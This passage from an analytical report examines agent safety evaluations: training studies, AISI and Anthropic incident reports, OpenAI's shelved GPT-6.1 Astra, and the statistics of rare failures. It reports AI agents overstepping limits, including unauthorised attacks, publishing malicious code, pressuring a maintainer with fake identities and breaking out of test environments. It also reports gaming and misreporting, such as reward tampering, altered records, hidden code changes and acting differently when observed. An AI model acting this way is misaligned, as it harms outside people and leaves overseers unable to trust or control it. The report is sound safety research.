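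The advice chats worked as well as the largest set of agent examples, though they contained only about a twenty-eighth as much text. They included no agentic work, so training on chats can improve an agent's behaviour if the chats teach it something it can use elsewhere. AI models wrote most of this material, and the models in the table learned by imitating it, so the table provides little evidence on whether human ratings would fix the problem.

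As another remedy, the team changed the chats used for reinforcement learning, keeping the users' requests but adding descriptions of tools, which the model never needed, and more varied instructions. This produced a small but significant improvement on the same tests.

An agent trained on scenarios like those in a test can pass the test and still misbehave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. Since its progress on the blackmail test, Anthropic has also published case studies of other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

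### Training on agents' own actions

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested what happens when the feedback does cover agentic work. The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky, such as freeing disk space without deleting anything important. An AI grader scores each run for safety from 0 to 3, where 0 means an action probably caused severe harm.

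All 19 open-weight models in the study scored poorly. They tended to act at the first opportunity when they should have gathered more information. Plaut then used DPO to train four of them on pairs of runs, with AI models choosing the better run in each pair. Safety improved greatly on tasks the models had not trained on, and most of the gain survived later training for helpfulness. He measured how much survived with

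persistence = (S then H − H only) / (S only − H only)

where each term is a safety score, S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. If the scores were 1.0 after helpfulness training alone, 2.0 after safety training alone and 1.84 after both in that order, persistence would be 84%, which is the average Plaut found.

The safer versions were also less helpful. Across all the training schedules, a linear fit between the safety and helpfulness scores explained 77% of the variation. Training on both goals together produced a result on the same line, even though the training data included runs that scored well on both. An agent could often score well on both by looking up the relevant facts and then offering the user clear options.

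These scores are averages too, so they could rise while a model's few disastrous runs stayed the same. Plaut's experiment shows that feedback on agentic work can shift an agent's usual behaviour, but each trial had 72 test tasks, which is too few to measure failures as rare as one in a thousand.

### AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found that agents in a cybersecurity exercise had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs.

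| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most severe case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of lasting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance stopped the attempt from succeeding.

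The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay away from outside systems. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. But some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

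Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 11% to 35%. But one agent left accounts, files and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so one bad run could lead to others. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions belonged to a single line of activity, which makes them closer to one large incident than to 19 separate ones, so we can't use them to estimate how often Mythos 5 would behave this way elsewhere.

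### Rare situations, frequent failures

Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests run for Anthropic. Anthropic's later assessment describes four incidents, covering seven runs and four models. According to their prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a configuration mistake meant that they did. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

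Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training for similar cases, using automated filters to pick out 9.2 million for an AI model to review. It found no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million would be about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic recreated the circumstances in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

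These figures are compatible because

rate of severe failures = chance of the situation × chance of failure in it

Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 runs, and the agent fails 80% of the time when it does. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 125,000, and 30,000 ordinary test runs would have a 79% chance of showing no failures. A failure can therefore be very rare in production and still be a systematic error that the agent usually repeats when the same situation arises.

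Random variation can also affect whether an agent stops a harmful action. An internal research model attacked outside systems, realised that one of them was real, and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time, so the original stop is weak evidence of good judgement. Mythos 5.1 did best of the nine models tested from that point, stopping about 14% of the time.

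Clear instructions had a larger effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company because it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Its safety training had not led it to check for permission. In reruns from key moments, it kept interacting with the company's system about 69% of the time, and evidence that the company was real hardly changed this (67%). A notice that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and most of those interactions were harmless reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

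Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the agent to carry out an attack. Filters it had already built for a released model would have blocked the three incidents it examined closely. This is a reason to expect less harm from the whole product, but it doesn't show that the underlying model is safer.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: better at finishing, worse at stopping

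OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also sometimes misreported what it had done.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was less likely to stop before finishing a task. But it could carry on without asking permission, sometimes with unsafe outside tools. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits, which resembles the one Plaut found between helpfulness and safety. These reports give no failure rates, so it isn't clear whether the model overstepped often or only in a few demanding tests.

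Whether the released GPT-6 Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol depends on the test. OpenAI says that it stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both findings can be correct, because a model can behave better across a broad set of tests but worse in a particular kind of situation.

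An agent's average success rate can rise while its expected harm grows. This could happen if, for example, an ordinary failure did 1 unit of harm and a severe one did 10,000.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 90% |
| Severe failures | 1 in 10,000 runs | 2 in 10,000 runs |
| Chance that a 1,000-run test shows any | 10% | 18% |
| Average cost per run | 1.2 | 2.1 |

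The newer agent fails half as often but costs almost twice as much per run. A 1,000-run test would easily detect the lower failure rate but probably miss both agents' severe failures.

### Feedback training as cause or cure

None of these events shows whether feedback training makes severe failures more or less common. Anthropic confirms that the models in the incidents it disclosed in July had been through their usual safety training, so that training did not prevent severe failures. But nobody ran the same exercises with versions that had skipped it, so there is no baseline for comparison.

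During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training at the same time. If its agents cause fewer incidents in future, it will also be hard to tell which of these changes was responsible.

Anthropic looked in its training for the cause of Mythos 5's habit of explaining away evidence that the systems were real, but found no single one. The habit did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and adding more alignment exercises to that stage made it less common in a separate test. This is some evidence that training can help, though it concerns a style of reasoning and not the rate of severe failures.

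Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more direct test of flawed rewards. The company deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments where it could score well by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

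This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce severe failures as well as the milder reward hacking seen in products such as Composer. It is not evidence about human feedback in particular, because cheating can earn reward from a unit test as well as from a careless rater. Anthropic says that cheating in training was not the only cause of the real incidents.

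A reward meant to improve behaviour can go wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was earning a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers, among other problems. The company discarded three days of training and, in a later review, flagged over 10% of its training environments for faults such as broken tasks and rewards that could be earned by cheating.

### How many clean runs are enough?

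If an agent fails severely with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no severe failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

| Runs without a severe failure | Highest rate still plausible |
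|---|---|
| 130 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 |

The first row matches the size of the Princeton study's airline test. The last is about the size of a simulation that OpenAI ran for GPT-6 Astra, using more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Even if that simulation had produced no severe failures, the true rate could still be as high as 55 in a million runs.

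Showing that training has reduced a rare failure takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that feedback training has halved a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 470,000 runs of the agent both with and without the training. Developers can reduce this number by testing situations where failures are likely, as Anthropic did, but this gives them the failure rate only in those situations, and they still have to estimate how often each one occurs in use.

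### Why production runs are not independent

Repeating the same tasks gives less evidence about rare failures than running the same number of different tasks. Suppose a developer runs 100 tasks 300 times each and sees no severe failure. If failure depended entirely on the task, the 30,000 runs would provide no more evidence than 100 runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3% instead of 0.01%. Users also bring tasks and tools that the tests didn't include. For example, before the incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

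Agents can also affect each other through shared systems, as AISI's agents did when they reused what earlier agents had left behind. Frequent updates cause a different problem, because if a developer changes the model every few hours, as Cursor can with Composer, many of its clean runs will have come from versions no longer in use.

The 3/n rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Some of its newer monitors, which read the model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because of the model's claims that everything was simulated.

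If an agent behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, more tests without failures don't show that it will behave well in use. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when it was told that no outside observer would see its answer, so its answers depended on who it thought would see them.

The error can also go the other way, because some of the 30% may be behaviour the newer models would avoid in a real system. In Anthropic's simulations, they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But Mythos 5 had also said this when it was on the real internet, and making its surroundings look more real did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the evidence that they were real was unmistakable.
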